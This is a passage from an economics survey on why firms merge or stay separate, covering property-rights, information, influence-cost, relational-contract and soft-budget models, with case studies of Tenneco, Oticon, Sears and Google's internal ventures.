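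Grossman and Hart tested their reasoning on American insurance. An agent who serves customers well gets much of the reward later, as commissions when those customers renew. If the insurance company owns the customer list, it can drive those customers away by raising prices in the agent's region, and the agent loses the commissions. If the agent owns the list, the agent can move the customers to another insurer, so the company has less reason to spend money on finding them.

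Agents should therefore own the list where renewals depend most on their work. Life insurance customers tend to keep their policies, while people switch car or home insurers more easily. As expected, agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance but only about 12% in life insurance. This supports the prediction, but the comparison covers only two kinds of insurance, which also differ in other ways. It also concerns ownership of a single asset, so it is weak evidence on whether two large firms should merge.

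Hart and Holmstrom (2002) acknowledge that the theory seems to describe owner-managed firms better than large companies. When two large companies merge, their chief executives often own little of either company before or after, so they may not lose bargaining power as a former owner does. Williamson's argument about neglected machines was also weaker for companies run by salaried managers. Riordan (2007), in *Vertical Integration*, adds that the ownership model's predictions are hard to test because they depend heavily on which investments each manager could make.

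### Seeing costs and controlling the accounts

Grossman and Hart assume that a merger doesn't in itself reveal anything new. They argue that if an owner can audit a division, it could also have arranged to audit an independent supplier. In 1990, Michael Riordan disputed their definition of a merger, arguing that what matters is who runs a firm's internal management systems, regardless of who owns the machines.

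Crémer uses two of Riordan's examples to show how the definitions differ. In one, a buyer purchases materials and contracts for the right to direct labour and equipment at a supplier's factory. Grossman and Hart would call the two firms separate because the supplier still owns its equipment. Riordan would call them merged because the buyer manages production. In the other example, the buyer leases a specialised machine to a supplier that runs its own factory, so Grossman and Hart would call the firms merged and Riordan would call them separate.

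Riordan defines a merger as a change that lets the owner see the supplier's costs more accurately. The owner can then make better decisions about production, but it also controls the measure that determines the manager's pay. In his deliberately simple model, the owner manipulates the accounts whenever it would otherwise owe the manager anything, so its promises of reward are as weak as Williamson argued.

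Suppose a part is worth 100 to a buyer and normally costs a supplier 80 to make. The supplier's manager can make an effort, at a personal cost of 5, that has a 30% chance of cutting the production cost to 40. An independent supplier keeps its costs secret. If the buyer offers 80, the supplier always accepts and the buyer gains 20. If the buyer offers 40, the supplier accepts only when its costs are low, so the buyer has a 30% chance of gaining 60, for an expected gain of 18. The buyer therefore offers 80. The manager makes the effort because a 30% chance of keeping an extra 40 is worth 12, which is more than the personal cost of 5. The expected surplus is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 20 − 5 = 27.

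After a merger, the owner can see the true cost and pays the manager a salary. The owner could promise a bonus of 20 for cutting the cost to 40, enough on average to compensate the manager for the effort. But the owner keeps the accounts and can charge other expenses to the division until the recorded cost is 80 again. A manager who expects this makes no effort, and the surplus falls to 20.

Secrecy can prevent worthwhile sales. If the buyer thought the chance of a low cost was above one third, it would offer only 40, and the sale would fall through whenever the cost turned out to be 80. A merged firm would not miss these sales. Riordan's trade-off is between using information about the cost well and giving someone a reason to lower it.

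Holmstrom and Tirole describe a real attempt to keep an outside measure after a merger. When General Motors bought the computer services company EDS, it issued non-voting shares whose value depended on EDS's performance. They presume the aim was to let investors keep judging EDS independently. The shares were much like the tracking stocks in Hanson's imaginary firm. But General Motors and EDS had trouble agreeing on transfer prices, and as long as General Motors controlled the terms of trade between them, it could influence the share price to some extent. Legal protections for shareholders helped, but they made the information more expensive to produce than before the merger.

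This case also partly reconciles the two definitions. A merger may give an owner special access to the accounts because access is one of the rights that contracts can't fully specify. Schmidt (1995) makes this argument about state-owned companies in *Incomplete Contracts and Privatization*. The British government presumably found it harder to get detailed information about British Telecom after selling it, since a company's owner chooses its transfer prices and how to record depreciation. Grossman and Hart allowed for this possibility in a footnote. But Riordan's answer to the puzzle depends on ownership changing who knows what, and he still regards why it should do so as an open question.

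### When a benevolent owner knows too much

In the models so far, the owner takes something from the manager. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows that a merger can weaken incentives even when the owner means well and would never cheat, because threats are harder for an owner to carry out when information is easier to get.

Suppose managers hold a job for up to two years, and half of them are able. In the first year, an able manager succeeds with probability 0.9 with extra effort and 0.5 without it. Other managers succeed with probability 0.2 whatever they do. The effort costs the manager 10, and staying for the second year is worth 50 to the manager.

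An owner who sees only results will replace a manager who fails, because eight out of nine managers who fail are not able, while a newcomer has an even chance of being able. An able manager can reduce the risk of dismissal from 0.5 to 0.1 by making the effort. That reduction is worth 0.4 × 50 = 20 to the manager, who therefore makes the effort.

A merger might give the owner direct information about the manager's ability. The owner can then tell that an able manager's failure was bad luck, and keeps the manager because a replacement would probably be no better and might be worse. Since the manager knows in advance that failure won't lead to dismissal, the manager no longer makes the effort, and the probability of success in the first year falls to 0.5.

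The informed owner can replace a poor manager who happened to succeed, but in this example the gain from doing so is too small to make up for the lost effort. If each success is worth 100 and nobody makes an extra effort in the final year, the two years produce an average of about 90, after subtracting the cost of effort, when the owner sees only results, and about 78 when the owner can see ability.

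The owner could threaten to dismiss every manager who fails, but a manager known to be able wouldn't believe it, because after a failure both would be better off if the owner dropped the threat. Good intentions don't help, since keeping the manager is fair and sensible at that point. The harm comes earlier, when an able manager who expects to be kept decides not to work as hard. An owner with perfect insight into its managers would have this problem in its purest form.

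A cash bonus of more than 25 for success would restore the effort in this example, so the result holds only if something prevents paying one. Perhaps a court couldn't verify the success, or the manager might not trust the accounts. The model also assumes that a merger makes it easier to learn about the manager's ability, which seems plausible when people work together but may not hold for every merger. If an outside customer could learn as much about the manager, staying separate would give no advantage.

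Crémer mentions a similar result for state-owned firms. If a government owns one firm in an otherwise private industry and runs it purely for the public good, the public can still be worse off than if all the firms were private, because the government cannot commit its firm to a production policy in advance. Schmidt finds that even a benevolent government may do better by selling a company and giving up the chance to see its costs. In all these cases, the owner makes the best decision at each moment but gets a worse result overall.

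Crémer finds the same inability to step back in models of repeated promises and of lobbying. His thesis persuasively describes what the models have in common, but it doesn't identify which model matters most in practice. He acknowledges this, because the different solutions to the puzzle are often compatible. They do call for different remedies, however. Protecting managers from a greedy owner would help in Riordan's model, but it would not help with the able manager who has stopped trying.

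### Why separate firms can't act as one

Crémer also poses the puzzle in reverse. Two firms that would gain from merging could instead sign a contract promising to act as if they had merged. If such a contract worked, they would get every benefit of a merger without merging, and no firm would have a reason to buy another.

If two firms each received half of their combined profit, neither would have a reason to hold up the other. But Hart and Tirole (1990) point out that a firm can hide its profits. For example, its owners might also own part of another company and have the firm buy an input from that company at an inflated price. This lowers the firm's recorded profit, and the owners get the money through the other company. The firm's partner may know about this and still be unable to write a contract that prevents it.

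Both versions of the puzzle appear in debates about privatisation. Schmidt notes that Williamson's argument, applied to a government, suggests that state ownership can never be worse than private ownership. But David Sappington and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1987 that private ownership can never be worse either. In their scheme, the government auctions the right to run the firm and promises to pay the full social value of whatever the firm produces. The winner then has an incentive to produce the right amount at low cost, and competition in the auction returns the expected profit to the government.

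If both arguments were correct, it would make no difference who owned the firm. But the auction contract would have to state the social value of everything the firm might produce in every possible future circumstance. If it left gaps, a government could pay less once the new owner had invested, and an owner who feared this would invest less. Crémer's solution to the original puzzle therefore works here too. Separate firms go on making decisions after they sign a contract, and the contract can't make those decisions match a common owner's.

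### Could a better contract replace ownership?

All of this depends on contracts having gaps. Grossman and Hart show that if the managers could write either their investments or their later decisions into the contract, they could reach the best outcome under any ownership. Critics have asked why the managers in the model can predict how their future bargaining will turn out but can't write a contract about the things they will be bargaining over.

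Grossman and Hart reply that forecasting the value of a decision can be much easier than describing the decision. Suppose a supplier may have to provide any one of 1,000 special services, each on a different machine and all worth about the same. A manager can estimate the benefit without knowing which service will be needed, but a contract covering every possibility would have to describe all 1,000, even though only one will be needed.

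Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged this kind of reasoning in 1999. They argued that people who can forecast the value of a service could sign a contract about values and describe the service later. Once they know which service is needed, both sides report what it is and what it is worth, under rules that make lying unprofitable. In theory this can often do as well as a contract that listed everything at the start, in which case ownership might not matter. Crémer mentions this question but sets it aside.

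Such rules often rely on punishing both sides when their reports disagree. But both sides would then rather cancel the punishment, and if they expect to cancel it, the threat no longer keeps them honest. Crémer's guide for managers describes the same problem with ordinary contracts. The owner of an oil well can't credibly threaten to stop supplying a refinery that buys too irregularly, because stopping would cost the owner too much. The Maskin and Tirole objection therefore shows that gaps in contracts make ownership matter only if the two sides also can't commit to not renegotiating.

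Some recent models give ownership a role under weaker assumptions. Schmitz finds in *The Proper Scope of Government Reconsidered* that ownership matters even when incentive contracts are feasible, provided one side knows something the other doesn't. In Ellingsen and Miettinen (2025), a buyer and its potential suppliers can write contracts about investments and control rights from the start, but can contract on production only once they know what is needed. If entering the market costs suppliers little, competition between them removes the bargaining problem. If only one supplier enters, the buyer should own the asset when the asset's most profitable use is expected to be the one the buyer prefers. Otherwise, the buyer should deal with an independent supplier.

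## Models of lobbying, promises and bailouts

In a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy*, edited by Alt and Shepsle (1990), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts objected that Grossman and Hart's theory about who controls physical assets can't explain what limits the size of a law firm or a consultancy. Such a firm owns little besides desks and computers, and its value lies in people who have learned to work together. Milgrom and Roberts looked instead for a disadvantage of authority itself. A head office that can make helpful interventions can also make harmful ones, and people in the firm will push for whichever interventions suit them.

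Some of the harm comes from bosses' meddling and self-interest, which Williamson also described. A firm could avoid most of it by appointing honest and sensible people. Milgrom and Roberts were more interested in what they called influence costs, which remain even when bosses are honest and sensible. These are the effort units spend on swaying central decisions, the losses from the distorted decisions, and the losses from measures to prevent lobbying.

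### Why units lobby

Head office relies on reports from below, often from the people its decision will affect. The manager who wants a new factory usually supplies the sales forecast for it. That manager may leave out awkward figures, or spend weeks on a presentation instead of running the division. Employees who hope for promotion may neglect their current work to polish their credentials. Managers may turn down risky but profitable investments because a failure would look bad.

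Milgrom and Roberts acknowledged in a 1988 essay that lobbying can also benefit a firm. For example, if making a case takes a lot of work, managers may do it only for projects they believe in. But much of the managers' lobbying effort offsets that of other managers.

Powell (2013), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, shows why lobbying continues even when it fools nobody. Suppose every division deserves a score of 100 for its prospects, and every manager can raise that score by 20 by putting extra work into lobbying. Head office knows this and subtracts 20 from every score it sees. The managers then gain nothing by lobbying, but if one of them stopped, head office would see a score of 100 and read it as 80, so they all continue.

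In Powell's model, a manager's level of lobbying is N × α × Δ × φ. N is the number of decisions that someone else controls, and α is how much the manager cares about them. Δ is how far apart the two sides' preferred decisions are, and φ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the decision-maker gives to the evidence the manager can distort. Lobbying at level x reduces the manager's payoff by x²/2. Each additional unit of lobbying reduces it by more than the last, because a manager gives up trivial tasks first to lobby, and important ones later.

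Suppose there are two managers and two decisions, and α × Δ × φ is 10 for both managers. If each controls one decision, each lobbies the other at level 10, at a cost of 50 each, or 100 in total. If one manager controls both decisions, that manager has no reason to lobby, but the other lobbies at level 20, which costs 200, twice the total when control is split. But if one manager's stake is more than about 1.7 times the other's, giving that manager both decisions reduces the total cost of lobbying.

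IBM's personal computer division shows what unified control can look like in practice. IBM reduced the division's independence in 1984. Powell reports that the division's head then regularly spent several days a week at headquarters in Armonk, New York, getting approvals and dealing with internal politics. Others had to look after many of the details at the division's offices in Boca Raton.

### Why head office keeps listening

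Head office can promise to ignore all lobbying, but it has a reason to break that promise when the lobbyists have something useful to say. Suppose a firm promises to promote whichever engineer gets the most done this year. By December, a different engineer has taken a management course and would be worth 30 more to the firm in the new job. This year's work is already finished, so head office gains 30 by breaking its promise and promoting that engineer. But the engineers expected this and spent part of the year on courses and credentials instead of their work, which cost the firm 50.

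Head office makes the best choice available at the time, like the well-informed owner in Crémer's model, yet the firm would be 20 better off if head office had been unable to make that choice. Punishing lobbyists is no easier than ignoring them, because the same document may be both a useful report and a piece of lobbying.

Head office can't always correct for the distortion either. Milgrom and Roberts use the example of the US Congress, which relies on the armed forces for information about what they need. Congress knows that their requests reflect personal ambition and rivalry between the services as well as real concern for national security. But it can't separate these motives, and even if it could, it would still have to guess what the officers know.

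### Rules that look wasteful

Head office can't count on itself to ignore a good argument, so it may do better not to hear the argument or to give up the power to decide. In their 1988 essay, Milgrom and Roberts discuss three ways to discourage lobbying. A firm can limit who takes part in decisions, change its criteria to favour people who do their ordinary work well, or pay people directly to spend their time productively. They conclude that a well-designed firm changes access and criteria first and uses pay only as a last resort.

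This helps explain some practices that look foolish. Promotion by seniority often puts the wrong person in a job, but employees can't gain seniority by lobbying. Milgrom and Roberts thought that Japanese firms could consult their employees widely because lifetime employment, small pay differences and promotion by seniority gave employees little to gain from swaying the outcome. Some universities make each school cover its costs from its own revenue, so that professors who envy a neighbouring school's salaries gain less by complaining. A firm may spin off a loss-making subsidiary to stop its managers from asking head office to cover the losses.

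These rules leave good investments unfunded, keep useful information from reaching head office, and leave money in places that need it less. Milgrom and Roberts count these losses as influence costs too, because a firm would have no reason to accept them if nobody lobbied. An owner who wanted to intervene whenever it helped would have to drop the rules, and the lobbying would return.

Powell finds that rigid rules are most useful when one manager controls everything, so some bureaucracy may be a sensible response to having a single boss. There is evidence that rigidly run firms perform worse, but if firms adopt rigid rules where lobbying is worst, the lobbying may be the cause, and they might do even worse without the rules.

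Milgrom and Roberts return to a real case, Tenneco's purchase of Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980. Tenneco meant to run Houston as an independent subsidiary, but within a year it lost 34% of Houston's managers, 25% of its exploration staff and 19% of its production staff. Houston had paid large bonuses to key people, but a Tenneco executive explained that the company had to "ensure internal equity". Milgrom and Roberts suggest that employees in other divisions envied the bonuses, or that Tenneco's executives wrongly believed they could safely cut the bonuses. But they give no direct evidence of lobbying, and Williamson's account of resentment over unequal pay fits the case just as well.

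### When an owner keeps its word

An owner who expects to deal with the same managers for years has a reason to keep promises that no court would enforce. Economists call such promises relational contracts.

In a repeated version of Williamson's problem, the manager can make an effort each year that costs the manager $40 and saves the firm S = $100. The owner promises to pay a bonus of b = $50 once the work is done. The owner values next year's money at δ times this year's, so if δ is 0.9, $100 next year is worth $90 today. If the owner ever breaks the promise, the manager never makes the effort again.

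Breaking the promise saves the owner b now. Keeping it means that the owner earns S − b next year and in every later year, which is worth

δ(S − b) + δ²(S − b) + … = δ(S − b)/(1 − δ).

The owner keeps the promise if b is no greater than this. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives b − δb ≤ δS − δb, which simplifies to

b ≤ δS.

With S = 100 and b = 50, δ must be at least 0.5. The manager needs a bonus of at least 40 to cover the effort, so an owner whose δ is below 0.4 can't make any promise that works.

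The manager's refusal to work is less of a threat if the owner has a fallback. Suppose that after breaking the promise the owner could hire a contractor and earn F a year. The condition becomes b ≤ δ(S − F). If F is 40, the owner can credibly promise a bonus of 50 only if δ is at least 0.83. An owner with a δ of 0.6 could credibly promise up to 60 without the contractor, but only 36 with one. The manager won't work for 36, so the owner earns 40 from the contractor instead of 50 from the manager, and the manager earns nothing.

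To be credible, a promised bonus must also be worth paying when it is largest. Suppose the owner promises the manager half of every saving. The saving is usually 100, but in one year out of twenty the manager finds one worth 600. The owner's half averages 62.5 a year, so with a δ of 0.8 the future of the arrangement is worth 4 × 62.5 = 250 to the owner. It makes sense for the owner to pay the usual bonus of 50 to preserve this, but when the bonus is 300 the owner does better by refusing to pay. A bonus capped at 200 would be credible, but it would weaken the manager's incentive to look for the biggest savings.

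Horvat's computer centre lost its bonus after this kind of success. Separate firms can have the same problem. Benjamin Klein's *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm* describes how General Motors bought car bodies from Fisher Body under a contract that worked well for more than five years. Then General Motors unexpectedly needed far more bodies, and Fisher took advantage of General Motors' contractual obligation to buy from it. Coase and others disputed that Fisher behaved this way.

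### Why promises can't copy a market

*Bringing the Market Inside the Firm?* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) used this reasoning to show that a firm cannot copy some market rewards. In one example, an expert working on a research project also develops a valuable by-product that the contract doesn't mention. An independent expert owns the by-product and can bargain over it, but if the expert is an employee, the firm owns it and can simply take it.

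Suppose the by-product is worth 100 to the client in a good year and 60 in a bad year, and an independent expert could always sell it elsewhere for 40. If the two split the gain from trade equally, the client pays 70 in a good year and 50 in a bad one. A client that employed the expert could promise the same amounts as bonuses, and the expert would then work as before. But this creates no more value than the market did. If the client refused to pay the extra 20 in a good year, the two could go back to trading as separate businesses with no combined loss. The client therefore has no reason to keep its promise, so the expert has no reason to believe it.

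In general, Baker and colleagues find that the gap between the largest and smallest bonus can't exceed the present value of what the promise adds over the best arrangement that doesn't rely on promises. The gap matters because a fixed salary can cover any part of the pay that never varies. In the example, the gap is 20 and the promise adds nothing, so the promise fails however patient the two sides are.

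This result assumes that separating is free. Baker and colleagues mention the cost of breaking up a firm as a reason to copy the market instead, but their condition leaves that cost out. If splitting up cost the two sides 30, and staying together without the promise were even worse, they could still honor a bonus that varied by 20. An exact copy is therefore possible when breaking up is expensive and the rewards don't vary much.

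A firm can also succeed by paying differently from the market. Suppose an hour of the expert's effort adds 3 to the by-product's value for the client but only 1 to its value elsewhere. Bargaining would give an independent expert 2 for that hour. A sufficiently patient firm could promise 2.5, because the stronger incentive creates extra value and the firm would lose by breaking its promise. Baker and colleagues present a similar case as an example of successful selective intervention.

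Ownership also affects which side is tempted to cheat. An employer can keep a product without paying the promised bonus, while an independent supplier can threaten to sell the product to someone else. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy conclude in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2002) that two businesses may merge or stay separate to make their promises easier to keep.

### Promises not to overrule

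An owner can also promise to leave a decision to someone else. Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy argued in a 1999 paper that within a firm the right to decide always stays at the top, because a boss can take back a delegated decision. A subordinate can have only informal authority, which lasts as long as the boss keeps a promise not to interfere.

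Suppose a division manager finds one project a year. Four out of five projects are worth 30 to head office, while the fifth costs it 40. The manager likes the costly projects best and wouldn't search at all without a chance of getting them approved. If head office approves everything, it gains 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 40 = 16 a year on average. When a costly project comes up, a veto saves 40 but ends the search. Head office therefore keeps a promise to approve everything only if 40 ≤ 16δ/(1 − δ), which requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.71.

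If head office couldn't tell the projects apart before approving them, it would never be tempted to use its veto, because the average project is worth having. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy concluded that what a boss knows affects the temptation to break promises as well as the quality of decisions. A firm might therefore choose to keep its boss poorly informed. *Hands Off! How Organizational Design Can Make Delegation Credible*, a working paper, argues more broadly that a firm's structure can give managers good reason not to overrule their staff. However, an owner can permanently hand over the right to decide only by selling the division.

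### Why funders finish bad projects

Competition among units depends on another promise that owners find hard to keep, to close the units that fail. Otherwise, a failing unit keeps using money and staff that a better one needs, and its managers have little to fear from losing. The economist János Kornai, who studied state-owned firms in Hungary, called the expectation of a rescue a soft budget constraint. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that a funder may rescue bad projects simply because that is profitable, even without the political motives often used to explain rescues, such as a government's wish to avoid unemployment.

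In their model, managers know from the start whether their projects are good or bad, but the funder finds out only after investing. Suppose every project needs an initial investment of 100. A good project pays back 150 after a year. A bad one pays nothing after a year and needs another 100 to finish, after which it pays 320 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The funder can improve the odds by supervising the project closely, at a cost of 200*a*² for a success probability of *a*.

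The funder chooses a to maximise 320a − 200a², which gives a = 0.8, an expected payment of 256 and a supervision cost of 128. By the time the funder discovers that the project is bad, the first 100 is already spent. Finishing the project takes another 100 and nets 256 − 128 − 100 = 28, while closing it brings in nothing. The funder therefore finishes the project and loses 72 on it overall.

Managers can do the same calculation. Suppose the manager of a bad project gains 10, in reputation and perks, if the funder finishes it and loses 10 if the funder closes it. A credible threat of closure would stop the manager from proposing the project, but without one the manager goes ahead. If one manager in four has a bad project, the funder earns 3 × 50 − 72 = 78 from every four proposals, instead of the 150 it could have earned from the three good ones alone.

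Threatening to punish the manager may not help, because the funder may need the manager to finish the job. The problem is worse if the funder is benevolent. Suppose that finishing a bad project would cost another 100 and bring in only 95 after the cost of supervision. A funder interested only in profit would refuse, but a benevolent funder would also count the manager's gain of 10, for a total of 105, and would finish the project.

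### How a second funder makes closure credible

Now suppose that two funders have 100 each. The first one pays for the first year and then has nothing left, so only the second can provide the money to finish a bad project. The second funder can't see how carefully the first has supervised the project, and this makes a rescue much harder to arrange:

1. If the second funder believes that the chance of success is 0.8, it asks for 125 out of the 320, since 0.8 × 125 = 100.
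2. That leaves 195 for the first funder, which now has less to gain from supervising and chooses a success probability of only 0.49.
3. The second funder anticipates this and asks for 205. The first funder then keeps 115, and the probability falls to 0.29.
4. At those odds the second funder would need almost 350, which is more than the project can ever pay, so it refuses to lend.

The first funder has to close the project, and a manager who expects this never proposes it. Dewatripont and Maskin add that a rescue may fail because agreeing on one is harder when there are more funders.

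A funder's spare cash matters more here than the funder's size. A large bank that has already lent out all its money can't easily rescue anyone, while a government that can print money can always afford a rescue. A single owner therefore can't get the same effect just by dividing its budget between two internal funds. If the owner can move money between the funds, or tell one what the other has learned, they amount to a single funder.

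The model leaves out reputation, which could also make closure credible. In the example, a funder that closes a bad project loses 28 today but may avoid losing 72 on each future bad project that its reputation deters. If one such project would otherwise arrive each year, closing is worthwhile when 28 ≤ 72δ/(1 − δ), which requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.28. As with bonuses, though, a single large temptation can outweigh the value of reputation. A funder with a δ of 0.8 values its reputation for toughness at 288, and would still rescue a huge project if finishing it brought in 400. Managers who understand this have a reason to make their projects as big as possible.

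Tough funding also discourages good but slow projects. Suppose the three capable managers could each choose a two-year project that costs 200, pays 400 and looks just like a bad project after one year. If small funders believe that most unfinished projects are bad, they close them all, so the capable managers choose quick projects and earn a total of 150. A large funder that financed the slow projects would make 600 on them and lose at most 200 on the bad one. Dewatripont and Maskin show that the same economy can settle into either pattern, because managers respond to what funders expect in ways that make those expectations come true.

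They suggest this might explain why British and American companies seemed more focused on short-term results than German and Japanese companies, which relied more on banks. The comparison is loose, as they call their model highly stylised and cite a study that found German companies relied less on outside finance than people commonly supposed.

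## Case studies of markets run under one owner

Many owners have promised their units the freedom or the rewards of independent firms. A few of these attempts are documented well enough to show which of the models' problems arose in practice. These cases range from an oil company with 1,200 employees to the whole of Hungarian industry.

### Tenneco and Houston Oil

Tenneco's purchase of Houston Oil and Minerals, an example that Milgrom and Roberts also used, joined two companies of very different sizes. Williamson describes Tenneco as the largest conglomerate in the United States, with almost 100,000 employees and sales of more than $15 billion a year. Houston had sales of $383 million and a reputation for bold exploration. Tenneco promised Houston independence and offered Houston's exploration staff salaries, bonuses and benefits that nobody else at Tenneco had.

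Tenneco took a long time to settle the details of this package, then dropped it for the sake of equal treatment. Meanwhile, independent oil producers were offering the same employees stock options, production bonuses and royalties on any oil they discovered. Within a year, so many of these employees had left that Tenneco could no longer keep Houston as a distinct unit.

A royalty is a legal claim on the oil itself, so a geologist who holds one doesn't depend on an employer's later views about fairness. Tenneco could offer only a promise about pay, and its executives had almost 100,000 other employees to keep content. This difference fits Williamson's argument about commitment. But the independents' offers would have tempted Houston's geologists whoever owned the company. Without turnover figures for similar oil companies that year, it is hard to say how many would have stayed if Tenneco had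 kept its word.

Some large companies avoided the problem by buying only part of a small one. Williamson cites a magazine report that such arrangements rose from 30 in 1980 to 140 in 1983. General Motors bought 11% of the software company Teknowledge and said that buying all of it would have killed the goose that laid the golden egg. A minority owner can't override the managers, though, so it gives up the power that was supposed to make a merger worthwhile.

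### Oticon

Oticon, a Danish maker of hearing aids, went much further than Tenneco. Foss (2001), in *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids*, reconstructed its experiment from published accounts and from interviews with the former chief executive and a personnel manager. Oticon's market share had fallen from 15% in 1979 to 7% by the end of 1987, partly because its managers expected hearing aids worn inside the ear to fail. Lars Kolind took over in 1988 and at first cut costs by requiring his personal approval for even trivial expenses.

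Kolind then did almost the opposite. In August 1991 Oticon moved its headquarters into a new building with no private offices or fixed desks, and abolished its departments. Kolind called the result the "spaghetti organization", and its designers said it would run on free market forces.

Any Oticon employee could propose a project and advertise for colleagues on an electronic noticeboard. Staff chose which projects to join, and at first each had to do at least three jobs, two of them outside their own field. Project leaders competed for staff and negotiated pay with them, which depended partly on measured performance. The company didn't use internal prices, but employees could buy about $800 of shares and managers about $7,500. Kolind invested about $4 million.

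A committee of Kolind and three senior managers still had to approve each project. It formally required only that the project suit Oticon's business and earn a positive return over three years at a discount rate of 30%. The committee reviewed projects every three months and often stopped them or moved their staff elsewhere, because technology had changed or the idea no longer looked good. Project groups lobbied committee members for high priority, which helped them attract staff.

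At a 1995 meeting advertised as "Take shots at top management!", frustrated employees complained that managers interrupted projects for no clear reason and that the company was much better at starting projects than at finishing them. From 1996 Oticon grouped its projects into three business teams, appointed project leaders from above, limited their control over pay and closed the noticeboard. Managers examined ideas more carefully before approving them and adopted a policy of finishing whatever they had approved. They thus interfered less with work in progress under the new hierarchy than they had when Oticon was run more like a market.

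Foss concludes that the committee's interventions discouraged staff and were the main reason for the retreat. Each intervention may have been sensible, as in Crémer's model of the well-informed owner. But Kolind had never committed himself to leaving projects alone, and apparently never meant to, because he thought a flexible company had to be able to stop them. Oticon therefore shows the effect of promising a free market while keeping the power to overrule it. The case is weaker evidence that an owner can't bind itself, since the later managers seem to have kept their promise.

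The experiment had other problems. About 70 projects were running at any time, and the company kept records of only the 10 to 20 largest. Nobody added up the hours each person had promised to different projects. Staff could leave for a better project whenever they liked, so leaders couldn't be sure of finishing anything. Some teams kept knowledge to themselves because they were competing for resources. Foss argues that simple rules, such as a limit of two projects per person, could have solved the scheduling problem, and therefore gives more weight to the interventions. This argument is plausible, but it rules out the alternatives one at a time, and Foss allows that many small problems together may have been costly.

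Oticon's results also make it hard to call the experiment a failure. Revenue rose from 477 million kroner in 1991 to 940 million in 1995, the profit margin rose from 1.8% to 12.4%, and the company halved its product development time. Revenue and margin continued to grow after the retreat, reaching 1,884 million kroner and 17.9% in 1999.

Foss mentions a theory by Jack Nickerson and Todd Zenger that a firm may do best by alternating between structures. Oticon had started work on in-the-ear hearing aids in 1979 and then shelved it. The spaghetti organization revived it, and several new products drew on it. Perhaps a few years of freedom let employees pursue ideas that the old bureaucracy had set aside, and a hierarchy was then better at finishing them. The financial results fit this account at least as well as they fit the view that the spaghetti organization failed.

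### Sears

Sears Holdings, which owned the American retail chains Sears and Kmart, announced in January 2008 that it would give its business units more autonomy. Each unit would have its own leader and profit and loss statement, and a group of senior executives would oversee the units. The chairman, Edward Lampert, a hedge fund manager, came up with the plan because he expected managers to make better decisions if each looked after their own unit. Some of the 30 or more units sold products such as appliances or clothes, while others owned brands, ran the website or provided services such as IT.

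*Sun Tzu at Sears* (2013), an article by journalist Mina Kimes, draws on interviews with more than 40 former executives to describe the results. Executives' bonuses depended on their own unit's operating profit. A unit that wanted help from the IT or personnel department had to sign a formal agreement with it or hire an outside contractor. The appliances unit had to pay fees to the unit that owned Kenmore, Sears's own appliance brand. The appliances unit could make more money from outside brands such as LG, so it gave them better positions in the stores.

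Suppose a Kenmore refrigerator earns Sears $100 and an LG refrigerator earns it $70, but the appliances unit must pay the Kenmore unit $40 for each Kenmore it sells. The appliances unit keeps $60 from a Kenmore and $70 from an LG, so it promotes the LG. Sears earns $30 less on each LG sold in place of a Kenmore, because the $40 fee would have stayed within the company. Craftsman, Sears's tool brand, dropped the idea of a tool with a battery from DieHard, another Sears brand, because it didn't want to pay DieHard more royalties. The clothing unit cut its shop-floor staff because it knew that salespeople from other departments would fill in.

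The units also fought over space in the weekly advertising circular until Lampert's advisers made them bid for it, an arrangement close to Coase's example of the department store. The auction stopped some of the arguments, but richer units could buy more space. In 2011 the sporting goods unit bought space on the cover of the Mother's Day circular for a minibike popular with young boys. A unit's bid reflects how much money it has and the profit it expects from an advertisement, but not how many customers the cover will attract to the other departments.

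Head office sometimes stayed out when it might have helped. In 2010 a group of executives proposed cutting the prices of goods such as milk and soda at several dozen Kmart stores to within 5% of Walmart's. The heads of the units agreed, but none would give up any profit to cover the $2 million cost, and the chief executive refused to lend the money. If the lower prices had attracted shoppers who brought in another $3 million of profit, spread evenly over 30 units, the company would have gained $1 million after the $2 million cost. But each unit would have gained $100,000 whether or not it contributed, so none would have had a reason to pay. Nobody knows whether the price cuts would have raised profits overall, but a common owner is supposed to be good at this kind of decision.

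At Tenneco and Oticon, top managers did harm by breaking their promises. But at Sears, most of the damage that Kimes describes came from units following their incentives. They neglected whatever didn't count towards their bonuses, such as the reputation of a shared brand, just as managers do in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Lampert compared Sears to a shopping street in Connecticut, where separate shops together attract customers. Unlike those shops, Sears's units shared staff and brands.

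Lampert replied to Kimes that decentralised systems look messier but produce better information over time, and that units would work together whenever it benefited them. Sears disputed a claim that disagreements between units had stopped its stores from opening at midnight on Thanksgiving in 2011, when some rivals did, but it didn't dispute what Kimes reported about Kenmore and Craftsman.

Sears's annual sales had fallen from $49.1 billion to $39.9 billion since Lampert's takeover in 2005, but the internal market can't explain the whole decline. Profits had already dropped by 45% by 2007, before the reorganisation. In 2012 Sears invested less than 1% of its revenue in stores and equipment, while Walmart invested 2.8%. A RetailWire article from January 2026, when only five Sears stores remained in the United States, mentions another complaint, that Lampert's fund had collected hundreds of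 millions of dollars in interest and fees from the company. The internal market's fees and bonuses do explain why particular units worked against each other. It is unclear how much of the lost business they caused, since shoppers were also leaving neglected stores for discount chains and the internet.

### Google's internal ventures

Around 2010 Google tried something very close to selective intervention. Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, quotes a report by the news site TechCrunch on the company's new "autonomous units", which needed almost no approvals from headquarters. Google would provide legal services, office space and travel, and leave everything else to the units. Primack (2011), in *Google exec talks acquisitions*, quotes Google vice president Marissa Mayer as saying that the company would buy a business and leave it very independent. Her examples were YouTube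 and Slide, a maker of games and apps for social networks.

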